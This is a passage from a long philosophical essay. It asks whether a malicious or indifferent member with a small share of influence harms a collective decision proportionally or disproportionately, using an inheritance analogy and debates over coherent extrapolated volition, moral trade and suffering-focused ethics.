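# Does a small share of influence for a morally bad agent make a collective decision worse in kind, or only by that share?

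## The question and the ideas it needs

Any group that makes a decision together may include bad people. A family dividing an inheritance can include a member who cares nothing for the rest, and an electorate of millions will include some who wish others harm. The question is how much damage such people can do when they hold only a small share of the influence. Bargaining theory, ethics and social choice theory (the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision) all bear on the answer. The question became more precise in a debate over coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal to have a very advanced AI carry out the idealised wishes of all humanity, including those of bad people.

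In a smaller version of the problem, one hundred people inherit an estate worth 100 million dollars and must agree on what to do with it. Ninety-nine of them want ordinary things, such as houses, school fees and a hospital for the town. The hundredth is a bad man, and his share of influence, *s*, is one per cent. On one view, the heirs lose roughly what one per cent of the estate would have bought. On another, he can ruin the whole inheritance, or the others should refuse to negotiate with him, whatever the outcome. The same disagreement arises if the hundred are choosing a common future instead of dividing money, but then nobody can take his portion and leave.

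### Indifference, malice and threats

Much depends on whether he is indifferent, malicious or a threatener. An indifferent agent doesn't care about the other heirs. He would spend a million on himself and let the hospital go unbuilt, but he gains nothing from anyone's suffering. A malicious agent wants the others harmed for its own sake and will give something up to see it happen. His motive may be sadism or hatred, but he may also believe they deserve it, so he need not see himself as a villain. The central example in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) is a group of fanatics who sincerely hold that heretics ought to suffer. A threatener gains nothing from burning the house down, but announces that he will do it unless he gets five million.

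A threatener and a malicious agent may say exactly the same things in a negotiation, but they would act differently if they knew that nobody would ever give in. The threatener would then have no reason to threaten, so a group with a firm reputation for refusing can deter him. Refusal doesn't deter the malicious agent, because he wants the harm itself. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew this distinction in a note he added in 2023 to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. He wrote of "spoilants", who prefer the reverse of what others want "genuinely and not as a negotiating tactic". His term is somewhat wider than "malicious agent", since it also covers people whose aims merely happen to bring about what everyone else most wants to avoid.

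In ordinary speech, "psychopath" can mean the cold man, the torturer or the extortionist. *What is malevolence?*, a survey of research on dark personality traits, treats psychopathy, sadism, vengefulness and spitefulness as separate traits. Most of these traits correlate positively, so someone high in psychopathy is more likely than average to be sadistic, but isn't necessarily so. The traits also lie on a continuum, and the point at which a person becomes "a psychopath" is fairly arbitrary. *Reimagining malevolence* further divides psychopathy into "primary" (cold, calculating, emotionally stable) and "secondary" (impulsive and antisocial). Both involve a lack of care for others, which is indifference rather than malice. The number of psychopaths is therefore not the number of people who want others to suffer, and how common lasting malice is remains a separate empirical question.

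Indifference can still do harm. Suppose the bad heir wants to put a tannery upstream of a village. He has nothing against the villagers, but they will drink the water, and they have no say in the estate. Arbital describes a larger version, the "selfish bastards" problem, in which a majority of humanity would happily legalise owning artificial people as slaves, so long as they were among the owners. An indifferent agent makes the decision worse only by his share if his comforts do not depend on other people's suffering. If they do, the damage depends largely on whether the victims have a say in the decision.

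### What the two answers claim

Suppose the inheritance would have brought the others 100 units of good without the bad man, on a scale where zero means the estate never existed. If it brings them 99 with him there, the loss is proportional to his share *s*, and a group that could have had value *V* gets about (1 − *s*)*V*. On this "lost opportunity" view of bad members, some of the possible good never comes about, but nobody is otherwise worse off.

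Those who speak of a difference in kind may mean any of three things, and they do not always say which.

- The loss far exceeds the share. The estate brings 60 units, so one per cent of the influence has cost forty per cent of the value. The heirs are still glad of the inheritance.
- The outcome is worse than nothing. The estate brings −20, and everyone but the bad man would have been better off without a will.
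- Inclusion is wrong whatever the outcome. The estate may bring 99, or even 101 because the bad man turns out to be good with money, and it was still wrong to give him a say.

An argument for one of these claims does not in general establish another. The only exception is a matter of arithmetic. If the outcome is below zero, the loss is greater than everything there was to gain, and so far greater than one per cent. The converse does not hold, because a disproportionate loss can still leave plenty of value. Nor does a disastrous outcome show that inclusion is wrong in itself. It counts against the procedure that led to it, and another procedure might include the same man with a loss of one unit. Someone who objects to his inclusion as such does not need to predict a disaster, and the mere possibility of one does not support the objection.

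Recent writers have worried most about the step from "less good" to "bad". Althaus, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes that malevolent and fanatical people might do more than leave the future short of what it could have been, and might steer it towards suffering on an enormous scale. Cederborg and Chi (2024), in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, suggest that a badly chosen goal for a powerful AI could turn out worse than human extinction. Such claims need a zero point, which is harder to set for a common future than for a legacy. If zero means that nobody exists, people will disagree about how bad that is. The claims also need to specify whose values are used to judge the outcome. Cederborg imagines a man named Bob who hates everyone and would see no defect in an AI that hurt people as much as possible. The figures here use the other heirs' values.

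Whether the total ends at 99 or below zero depends heavily on the harm ratio *h*, which is the number of units of harm a malicious agent can do with the resources that would give others one unit of benefit. Suppose each of the hundred heirs takes a million, and the malicious one spends his on hurting the rest. The others produce 99 units of good and he produces *h* units of harm, so the total is 99 − *h*. If *h* is 1, the total is 98, which is close to a proportional loss. If *h* is 100, the ratio in Yudkowsky's note, the total is −1. It is hard to determine a realistic value of *h*.

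### A portion, a vote or a seat

"One per cent of the influence" can mean different things. In the calculation above, it meant a private portion that its holder can use as he likes. He can do no more with it than a million dollars allows. If he is indifferent and does no incidental harm, the loss is almost by definition proportional to his share.

Under majority rule, by contrast, one ballot in a hundred decides nothing unless the others split almost evenly, so a lone sadist has practically no influence, while a bloc of 51 has all of it. Cederborg and Chi point out that a solid majority of 51 per cent with only a faint preference for hurting the other 49 per cent would get its way in full. A group can avoid this sudden jump in influence by drawing one ballot at random and following it. The bad heir then has one chance in a hundred of controlling the entire estate. If harm grows in proportion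 to resources, the expected result is the same 99 − *h* as before, but any actual draw gives the other heirs either everything they wanted or the worst that he can do with 100 million dollars.

If each heir has a seat at a bargaining table, they talk until they all agree, and what each can demand depends on what he would get if the talks failed. Economists call the outcome without a deal the disagreement point. If each heir would then walk away with his million, nobody will accept a deal that is worth less to him than that. If the estate would go to the state instead, everyone loses if the talks fail, and the heir who minds that least can hold out longest. One seat in a hundred can therefore be worth very different amounts, depending on the disagreement point.

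To describe such bargains exactly, we need a measure of what people want. A utility is a number assigned to each outcome, higher for outcomes the person prefers, with the gaps between numbers set by the gambles the person would accept. If an heir finds a car for certain exactly as good as an even chance of a house or nothing, then the car's utility is halfway between the utilities of nothing and the house. Utility in this sense is not pleasure, and it can depend on what happens to other people, rising when they do well if the heir is kind and when they suffer if he is malicious. The definition doesn't make a unit on one person's scale equal to a unit on another's, so any rule that adds or compares different people's utilities needs a further assumption.

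A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and no one worse off, by each person's own preferences, so identifying one requires no comparison between people. Ordinary heirs can find many such improvements. If one wants the piano and another wants the boat, they can swap. With a malicious heir, Pareto improvements become scarce, because whatever pleases the others displeases him. Even the swap leaves him worse off by his own preferences, since two people are now happier. Requiring that no one be made worse off can therefore let him veto any change that benefits the others. The problem can also arise when the stakes are small. A comment under Cederborg's post suggests trying it with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking.

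### Where the question arose

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces extrapolated preferences with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he asks for box A. His friend knows the diamond is in box B, so handing over box A would give Fred what he asked for but not what he wanted. Fred's extrapolated preference is the one he would have if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky extended the idea to what people would want if they had thought longer, grown up further together, and were more like the people they wish to be.

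A harder example involves malice. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating Steve one day. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the murder as part of what Fred wants. But Fred already disapproves of his own hatred, so his case differs from that of a malicious person who endorses their hatred.

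CEV would do this for everybody alive, some six billion people at the time, and would act where their extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky had several reasons for including everyone. He saw the programmers as ordinary people with no claim to a larger vote than anyone else's, and he wanted to give no group a motive to fight over the machine. He also asked himself what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and honestly feared getting it wrong. He would tell them to include the whole world rather than trust their present values, so he thought he should do the same. When a correspondent asked whether the wisest people's vision might make a better goal, he replied that weighting people by wisdom or kindness "smacks of disenfranchisement", and that somebody would first have to define kindness. He also rejected starting with an AI that serves each person's wishes separately.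 He argued that people in private worlds would have no way back to rewrite the rules between them, whereas a collective decision could still give people private worlds later.

Yudkowsky did consider a case in which only 20 per cent of humanity is nice and the rest have what he called "bastard volitions". Selfishness would keep the rest from voting themselves into hell, but they might let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, or vote to shut out the nice 20 per cent. The danger in this case comes from a bad majority that is mostly indifferent rather than malicious. A malicious one per cent would seem to pose little danger under the rule Yudkowsky first sketched. Wishes would count by strength and clarity as well as by number, so a firm 10 per cent might block a muddled 60 per cent, and blocking something would be easier than bringing it about. He also expected hatreds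 to cancel out and goodwill to add up. One sadist among 100 people would then face 99 firm refusals. But Yudkowsky demoted the rule in the same paper because he feared that so much compromise would lock in the programmers' first design, which left open how conflicting wishes should combine.

The model later used to fill this gap was designed for a different problem. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, trace it to a suggestion that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2006. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, considers one person who does not know which moral theory is true. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to the probability that the person gives it. The delegates bargain and then vote. They believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always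 wins. This false belief keeps a majority from ignoring the other delegates. Someone who gives 90 per cent to egoism and 10 per cent to utilitarianism would live mostly selfishly, but might give some of his income to research on threats to human survival, because the utilitarian delegates would concede every other issue to get that.

Newberry and Ord call the voting rule proportional chances voting, and consider it a virtue that every party has reason to bargain with even small minorities. They distinguish it from "random dictator", a lottery in which one voter gets his way, because their delegates negotiate before the draw. Each delegate still expects the lottery if the negotiations fail. This disagreement point is the random-dictator baseline, where one participant, drawn with probability equal to his share, decides everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt later took up Bostrom's metaphor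 using formal bargaining theory in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024).

Arbital's entry on CEV applied the parliament to people instead of moral theories. This was attractive because it could protect minorities with strong convictions. For example, a small group that cares intensely about animals could use its limited influence on that one issue and prevail over a majority that hardly cares. Cederborg calls this parliament, in which each of billions of people has a delegate, parliamentary CEV (PCEV). Cederborg and Chi attribute the problem to the change from theories to people. The moral theories that one person finds plausible are unlikely to require that the other theories suffer as much as possible, but among billions of people, some will want their neighbours to suffer that much. The random-dictator baseline gives those few a bargaining advantage that went unnoticed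 for years.

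## The view that a bad member costs the group only his share

People who want their neighbours to suffer that much are presumably rare. More commonly, a bad man wants money, comfort and his own way, and doesn't care who goes without. If the hundredth heir is like that, there is a good case that he costs the others about one per cent of the estate, and possibly much less.

### The arithmetic

Let the estate be worth 1 if all hundred heirs used it as the ninety-nine would. The bad man controls a share *s*, and *b* measures how much good he does with each dollar compared with what the others would have done. If his million does as much good as anyone else's, *b* is 1. If it does no good at all, *b* is 0. The total is then

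*V* = (1 − *s*) · 1 + *s* · *b*

Suppose the bad member's share, *s*, is one per cent. If he buries his million in the garden, *b* is 0 and the total is 0.99. If he spends it enjoying himself, the others will probably give that some value, since he is a person too, and with *b* at 0.5 the total is 0.995. The loss is always *s*(1 − *b*), so it cannot exceed *s* unless *b* is negative. There is no tipping point, so ten such men among the hundred would reduce the total by at most ten per cent.

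Even 0.5 may be too low. The ordinary heirs also spend most of their money on themselves, and a selfish man's house is worth about as much as a kind man's. The bad man differs in giving nothing to the hospital. If each of the others gives it a tenth of his money, and the bad man wastes the same fraction of his, then *b* is 0.9 and the total is 0.999.

The formula assumes that the shares are separable, meaning that the value of what the ninety-nine do with their money does not depend on what he does with his. It also assumes that his *b* is not negative and that he cannot get more than his share.

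### What a selfish man will settle for

A selfish man's first house matters more to him than his fifth, so he may accept much less than his share. Suppose his utility is the square root of the money he has, and that if the heirs fail to agree they will draw one ballot for the whole estate. He then has a one per cent chance of 100 million dollars. The square root of 100 million is 10,000, so the gamble is worth 100 to him, which is also the utility of 10,000 dollars for certain. He would rather take any sum above that than risk the draw. He may hold out for more, but his minimum is a hundredth of the million that a proportional split would give him. In general, a man with this utility would settle for a fraction *s*² of the total. (A man who wants harm can drive a far harder bargain from the same starting point.)

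Great wealth might make a bad member generous as well as easy to satisfy. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought, considers a future in which decision-makers are millions of times richer than anyone today. The version in Forethought's *Better Futures* series writes a person's utility as *f*(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is what he spends on himself, *y* is what he spends on others, and *f* flattens as *x* grows. For example, if *x* and *y* are in millions of dollars and *f*(*x*) is 20√*x*, he prefers to keep the first 100 million and give away the rest. With one million he gives nothing, and with a billion he gives 900 million, although his character has not changed.

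MacAskill and Moorhouse accept only part of this argument. They agree that vast resources will mostly go to the desires whose returns diminish most slowly, but those desires need not be kind. Someone might want two thousand years of bliss twice as much as one thousand, or want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Today's billionaires also seem to give away little of their income. Forethought estimates their wealth at about 16 trillion dollars, which would yield some 800 billion a year at a five per cent return, and their giving at roughly 50 billion a year, or six per cent of that income. Their giving is a larger share of what they spend, perhaps 20 to 50 per cent, because they reinvest so much. Both percentages are rough estimates, and MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the comparison as weak evidence.

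Still, a man with unlimited appetites doesn't change the proportional result. If he fills his own portion of the sky with shrines to himself, his *b* is 0 and the others lose *s*, which is his whole share but no more. Wishes about rank are a bigger problem. A man who wants a bigger monument than his rival's gains as much when the rival's shrinks as when his own grows, so he has a reason to spend money spoiling what others have, even if he bears them no ill will.

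Not all of people's wishes are selfish. A commenter on Arbital accepts that growing resources remove most conflict between people who "just want to live happy, normal lives", but points out that many people also care about what happens in the world at large. Those wishes compete for resources however plentiful the resources are.

### Paying him to stop

An indifferent man may still do harm as a side effect, as with the tannery. The villagers can't bargain for clean water themselves, but someone else may bargain for them.

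One example, from Arbital, is a small group that cares intensely about animals. Yudkowsky expected such a group to get its way because, once a very advanced AI has made everyone rich, hardly anybody would gain much from hurting animals. He also thought it fair that the group should have to use some of its influence to protect animals, instead of having the programmers build in that protection from the start. Other people may not care about animals, and the programmers have no obvious reason to favour one side.

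The tannery case works the same way. Suppose the tannery would bring the bad man 50,000 dollars, and twenty of the other heirs would each give 5,000 to keep the river clean, or 100,000 in total. They offer him 70,000, he accepts, and the river stays clean. The payment is 0.07 per cent of the estate, and most of it isn't lost, since he will spend it on something. The majority's mild decency protects the villagers as a vote would.

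This only works if enough people care about the victims and can offer him something he would accept in exchange. An indifferent man will nearly always accept some feasible offer, but a malicious one may refuse them all. A large group of indifferent people can also want more than the others are able to give. In Yudkowsky's example of the selfish majority, 90 per cent of humanity get so much out of being "God-Emperors" over artificial people that the remaining 10 per cent can't offer them enough to stop. It would be much easier to reach a deal with one man in a hundred who has a tannery.

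Paying people to stop doing something can also encourage others to start doing it in order to be paid. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives the example of someone who begins to eat meat in the hope that vegetarians will pay him to give it up. The bad heir might likewise draw up plans for a tannery he never wanted, which would make him a threatener. The others would then do better with a firm policy of never paying anyone to drop plans for a new tannery. Ord expects the problem to limit itself, because people would stop offering payment if they believed that their offers made things worse overall.

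### Trading with people one disagrees with

The payment for the river is an example of what Ord calls moral trade, which is trade made possible by differences between people's moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor and thinks that animals don't matter morally. She agrees to give one per cent of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the trade makes the world better.

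People can trade even when they are directly opposed on an issue. Rebecca is about to give 1,000 dollars to a gun rights charity, and Christopher is about to give the same amount to a campaign for gun control. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they both give to Oxfam instead. The deal makes sense even if each of them is biased. If each believes their own campaign is twice as effective as the other, each sees the two gifts together as equivalent to a single gift of 500 dollars to their own side. Sending 2,000 dollars to Oxfam is then better so long as a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to the campaign. One party may also trade for purely selfish reasons, like someone Victoria pays to become a vegetarian, so a bad man can take part without having any moral views.

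In moral trade, the disagreement point is what the parties would do without a deal. This supports the view that a bad member makes the decision worse only by his share. If every heir can take his million and leave, the ninety-nine have at least 0.99 by their own values before any bargaining. A deal can raise that figure, and they would refuse any deal that lowered it.

The protection covers only the parties to a trade. If one of the others sells the bad man a riverside field for his tannery, both of them gain but the village loses. Ord admits that nothing guarantees a good result for outsiders, though he thinks such harms would be very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views took part.

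In practice there is little moral trade. Victoria has to trust that Paul has given up meat and that he wouldn't have done so anyway. A contract can help with the first problem but hardly with the second. Before the American election of 2012, a website called Repledge offered to match donations to the Republicans against donations to the Democrats and send both to charity. It went offline before anyone could make a trade, apparently because of unresolved legal questions about political donations. So the ninety-nine should not count on large gains from trade, though they can reach 0.99 without them.

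### How much a small group can secure

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reverse question of how much a small good minority could achieve among people who mostly want other things. The minority could be as small as one person in a million, weighted by power. If so few can secure most of what they value, then ninety-nine decent heirs should lose little to one indifferent man.

The case for optimism in *Convergence and Compromise* depends on people wanting different resources. Suppose most people hold ordinary moral views and would be content with a splendid civilisation in our galaxy. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible and don't mind where it is. The first group can take the Milky Way and the second all the other reachable galaxies. Each then has almost everything it wants, and this might be possible even if one group were much smaller than the other.

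Some groups can even use the same resources. If one group cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom, they may settle on a society of people who are both very blissful and very wise. Forethought calls such views "resource-compatible". Each group can get far more from a shared society than from dividing the resources.

Trade helps much less when both sides value every additional galaxy as much as the last and each wants to use it in its own way. Two groups who both care about worship but serve different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. But if they can't trade, each can still keep its own portion, which is the proportional result again, without the extra gains from trade.

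MacAskill and Moorhouse make a major exception for threats. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over resources for purposes he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he would probably have been better off if she had never existed. Forethought also calculates the effect of using one per cent of all resources to carry out threats. If harms and benefits weigh equally, the future loses two percentage points of value, one for the good those resources would have done and one for the harm they do instead. If harms weigh a hundred times as much, the future's total value is below zero.

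They conclude that, without such threats, trade would fall short of a mostly great future only on views where value keeps rising in proportion to resources. If even a small but meaningful fraction of resources goes to carrying out threats, they think a mostly great future is likely on only one kind of view, where value has an upper limit, good and bad count on a single scale, and harm does not weigh very heavily. They admit they have not looked deeply into threats, and they doubt whether all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. Their general outlook is also cautious. After working through the arguments about trade and agreement, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at five to ten per cent of what it might be, up from his earlier estimate of less than one per cent.

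### When the formula fails

A slightly negative *b* does little damage. The result fails badly only if *b* is far below zero, which depends on the harm ratio.

It is harder to be sure that the bad man can't get more than his share. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* notes that each party's gains from voluntary trade are typically in proportion to what he started with, so a man who brings one per cent of the wealth would take about one per cent of the gains. But trade also moves particular resources to the people who want them most. Suppose ninety of the hundred heirs want only a house in town, while the other ten, including the bad man, want as much distant land as they can get. If the ninety sell the ten their claims to the land, he ends up with about a tenth of it, although his share of the estate was one per cent.

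The ninety have lost nothing by their own values, but anyone who cares what happens on that land may lose ten times as much as *s* would suggest. Forethought relies on the same effect to help altruists. It roughly guesses that if one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists make up about one in a hundred of the people whose wants keep growing with their wealth. That is encouraging if the unusual people with boundless aims are mostly kind, but the selfish ones among them get the same advantage.

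Shares can also change over time. If the bad man's money grows at five per cent a year and everyone else's at three, his share rises from one per cent to about six and a half per cent after a century. Forethought suggests that this might favour altruists, who have reason to save for people not yet born, but a patient egoist can save just as well. The group's loss still matches his share, provided that *s* is his share when the important decisions are made. This no longer holds if he can use threats or bargaining leverage, because he can then direct resources that never belonged to him.

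Separability is the assumption most likely to fail when nobody is malicious. Suppose the heirs want a hospital that costs exactly 100 million dollars, and a partly built one would be useless. If an indifferent man keeps his million, the others can't build it and get nothing they wanted, even though he has harmed nobody and taken only what was his. They may be able to persuade him to contribute by offering free treatment for life or his name above the door, but he is in a strong position to ask for more.

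Many choices about a shared future are like this, since a country can't easily have two constitutions or two climates. Forethought compares the problem to a fork in a road. Two groups may agree for a long time, first on curing easily curable diseases and then on ending extreme poverty, until the best future for one rules out the best for the other.

Small compromises can then produce a large loss. Suppose that a good future needs fifty things to go right, that its value is the product of how well each one goes, and that the bad man's influence makes each one per cent worse. The future then has 0.99^50, or about 60.5 per cent, of the value it would otherwise have had. The others have lost nearly forty per cent of the value to a man with one per cent of the influence. This is a difference in kind in the mildest sense, because the loss is far larger than the share, and it involves no malice.

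How likely that is depends on how exacting the others are. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the best futures are a narrow target, so slightly different aims can miss most of the value. For people who mainly want health, company and a decent place to live, many futures are about equally good, and a one per cent change in each of fifty things would hardly matter.

If the group drew one ballot at random, the formula would hold again as an expected value, even for choices that can't be divided. But *b* would then be the value of a whole world run as the bad man likes. That could be much lower than the value of what he does with a million dollars, since with complete control he could make the others work for him. It could also be fairly high, if he soon had all he wanted and took no interest in the rest. The post *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* disputes the common belief that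 Putin would still do terrible things with the world if he had everything he wanted, no longer had to fight to stay in power, and could make himself wiser. If the post is right, *b* might be above zero even for him, and a one per cent chance of his winning the draw would lower the expected value by less than one per cent.

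## Whether a small evil can outweigh or spoil a large good

An heir who wants the others to suffer will push *b*, the good he does with each dollar, below zero on purpose. Suppose he doesn't bargain with anyone and spends his whole million on doing harm. His *b* is then −*h*, the harm ratio with a minus sign, and the formula for the estate becomes

*V* = (1 − *s*) − *s* · *h* = 1 − *s*(1 + *h*)

The total is zero when *s*(1 + *h*) equals 1. The break-even share, above which the estate is worse than nothing, is therefore

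*s*\* = 1/(1 + *h*)

| Harm ratio *h* | Total value when *s* is 1% | Loss | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 | about 9.1% |
| 99 | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 1.01 | about 0.99% |

For any fixed *h*, the loss is proportional to *s*. If *h* is 10, each malicious heir lowers the group's total by 0.11. Nine of them leave a total of 0.01, and a tenth brings it to −0.10, so the heirs would have been better off without an estate. The loss can therefore grow in proportion to the share and still turn a good outcome into a bad one. Both sides of the argument over whether the damage is "only a matter of degree" may be right.

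The formula also gives the harm ratio at which a malicious group of a given size breaks even, which is (1 − *s*)/*s*. This ratio rises as the group shrinks, from 999 for one person in a thousand to 999,999 for one in a million.

A malicious man may want things besides cruelty. If he spends a tenth of his money on cruelty at a ratio of 100 and wastes the rest, he does as much damage as someone with the same amount who spends it all on cruelty at a ratio of 10, and the total is 0.89.

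### How large the harm ratio might be

In ordinary life, small things can easily destroy far more valuable ones. A match costing a penny can burn down a house worth 300,000 dollars. But someone who only destroys what others have built can at worst reduce the total value to zero. An outcome worse than nothing has to contain something bad in itself, and suffering is the obvious candidate.

Yudkowsky's note on Arbital calls a high harm ratio "negative skew". His figure of 100 illustrates the idea and is not a measurement. To see what a real figure would depend on, it helps to write

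*h* = *w* · *D*/*G*

Here *D* is the suffering that the malicious man produces with a unit of resources, *G* is the happiness that the others produce with the same amount, and *w* is the moral weight of a unit of suffering compared with a unit of happiness.

The usual argument for a high ratio starts from experience. The worst pain seems far more intense than the best pleasure, and few people would accept an hour of burning in return for an hour of any delight they have known. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, suggests that this imbalance is a product of evolution. A deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than one act of mating increases it, so natural selection would have favored animals for which the injury felt worse than the mating felt good. A designed mind need not have the same imbalance. Shulman imagines computing hardware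 that turns energy into as much pleasure as possible ("hedonium") or as much pain as possible ("dolorium"), and by symmetry he expects the same energy to produce equal amounts of each. If the malicious heir filled his portion with dolorium and the others filled theirs with hedonium, *D*/*G* would then be 1. With equal moral weights, the total would be 0.98.

In the comments, a reader, Gwern, objected that the asymmetry might go deeper than evolution. Far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and it is easy to cause horrific pain by stimulating a nerve but hard to induce pleasure. Shulman replied that evolution tied pain to damage because damage is easy to detect in one spot, and that an artificial mind need not copy the connection. This answers the point about nerves but doesn't show that the yields are equal. Shulman expects symmetry by default because he sees no reason to expect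 anything else. In a 2017 reply to Shulman, the philosopher Simon Knutsson distinguishes energy efficiency from intensity. The pleasure that takes the least energy per unit could be very faint.

Even if Shulman is right about the two yields, *h* could still be enormous, because most people would spend their portion on things like houses and hospitals, not hedonium. Shulman expects resources used for other purposes to matter orders of magnitude less. If ordinary life yields a thousandth of the happiness that hedonium would, then *h* is 1,000 for one malicious heir who fills his portion with dolorium, and the total is −9.01. But he may not produce suffering that efficiently either. A fanatic who wants heretics to burn might have no interest in anonymous pain in a machine. If his victims must be people much like us, they will feel pain as evolved creatures do, and Shulman's point about designed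 minds no longer lowers *h*.

The others could raise *G* by redesigning themselves or their descendants. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* considers whether artificial minds could be motivated by "gradients of bliss", with no pain. It leaves open whether that is possible, and calls it doubtful that our robot descendants would adopt such a design out of altruism.

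That leaves the moral weight, *w*. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* grants for the sake of argument that the worst suffering and the best happiness could be equally intense, but denies that they would then matter equally. It argues that someone in agony needs help urgently, whereas nobody is there to miss a possible joy that never comes about. It also disputes the claim that limited experience of bliss biases us against happiness, since we have had just as little experience of the worst suffering. Evolution may instead have biased us the other way, by making us ready to do almost anything to go on existing. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls this "existence bias", and it would make us too quick to believe that happiness makes up for suffering.

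These considerations don't give a value for *h*, but they show that anyone who confidently puts it near 1 needs three things to be true: that malicious agents are no better at producing suffering than others are at producing happiness, that suffering and happiness are similarly intense per unit of resources, and that they count equally. If suffering outweighs happiness by a factor of a hundred in any of these respects, a one per cent share for malicious agents is enough to bring the total below zero.

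### Private worlds with victims in them

Giving everyone a world of their own would stop the malicious heir from reaching his neighbours, but he could still create new people and torment them. A rule against copying living people without their consent would protect his enemies but not the people he invents.

Someone who favours private worlds can reply that they still guarantee a minimum, because everyone now alive gets a world that suits them, which is much better than everyone dying. If only the living count, that is true, and the malicious heir causes no loss. But if the invented people count too, the total is 0.99 − 0.01*h*, which is worse than extinction when *h* is above 99. The two sides can agree about what happens in every world and still disagree about whether the arrangement is good, because they disagree about whose suffering counts.

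Not every unpleasant owner would want his creatures to suffer. A vain man might want a court of flatterers who rank below him. He would gain from their low rank, not their suffering, and might prefer them contented. His world could be distasteful without having a negative total value. The formula should therefore use the share of owners who would want their creatures to suffer.

A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible may also object to the ninety-nine pleasant worlds, seeing a private estate with a lake and a few friends as an almost complete waste of a galaxy. On this view, malice isn't responsible for most of the loss. The waste also makes *G* small, so one owner who pursues suffering efficiently can more easily outweigh everybody else.

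Whether the other owners could forbid the torture depends on how the group combines their wishes. If they can't, they can only hope that *h* is low or that such owners are very rare.

### Views on which no amount of good is enough

So far, *h* has been a number, which means enough happiness could always make up for the harm. Some philosophers deny this and hold that some suffering is so bad that no amount of good can compensate for it. Such views are called lexical because they rank outcomes as a dictionary orders words, where a later letter matters only when the earlier letters are the same.

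Suppose each outcome is scored with a pair of numbers. The first is minus the number of tortured lives, and the second is the total value of everything else. An estate that brings 99 units of good and one tortured life scores (−1, 99), and having no estate scores (0, 0). On a lexical view, the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. Having no estate is therefore better, and would be even if the 99 were 99 billion, so the break-even share is zero.

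Knutsson (2016) distinguishes strong and weak versions of these views. On a strong version, any amount of the worse thing outweighs any amount of the lesser thing. On a weak version, some amount of the worse thing outweighs any amount of the lesser thing, but that amount may be very large. Knutsson finds it plausible that some forms of torture outweigh any amount of good. Jamie Mayerfeld holds at least that the lifelong torture of one person outweighs the lifelong bliss of any number of others, which leaves open whether some good other than bliss could compensate for it.

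On a weak version of the view, the size of the estate matters as well as the bad heir's share. Suppose that no good can outweigh 10,000 years of torture, and that the bad heir's one per cent of the estate pays for 1,000. A large enough good may still outweigh those 1,000 years. If the estate then grows a hundredfold, the bad heir's share is still one per cent, but it pays for 100,000 years, and the outcome is worse than nothing however rich the other heirs have become.

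Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows how a strong version could follow from two main premises. The first is that adding happy lives to the world, however many, would make it worse if they came with enough lives that are just barely not worth living. The second is that some number of tortured lives, *m*, would be worse than any number of those barely bad lives.

From these he derives that one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad ones. Suppose it weren't. Then one tortured life would be at least as good as some number *k* of barely bad lives, so *m* tortured lives would be at least as good as *mk* barely bad ones, which contradicts the second premise. By the first premise, enough barely bad lives outweigh any number of happy ones. A single tortured life is worse than all those barely bad lives, so it also outweighs any number of happy ones.

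The derivation also assumes that any two populations can be compared, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that the ranking of two groups doesn't depend on who else exists. Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion. He thinks its worst implication is that extinction seems desirable, since a long future will almost certainly contain at least one such life. Someone who accepts the conclusion could reply by setting the threshold at suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever experience it. This reply is much weaker when the group making the decision includes a malicious agent, who may create such a life deliberately.

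Requiring a large number of tortured lives doesn't help much either. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people, so if one in 10¹⁸ of them were tortured, there would be ten billion tortured lives. One can avoid the conclusion by denying a premise, for instance by accepting that enough barely bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony, or that some lives are so good that they justify any number of barely bad ones. Many people would find either hard to believe.

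Lexical views also have trouble with risk. If no good can compensate for torture, it is natural to think that none can compensate for even a tiny chance of it. Giving a malicious heir a billionth of the influence would then be intolerable, but so would almost any plan for the future, including plans that leave him out, because they too carry some chance of torture. To explain why malicious members in particular matter so much, a lexical view needs some way to treat very small chances differently from larger ones.

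### The objection from small steps

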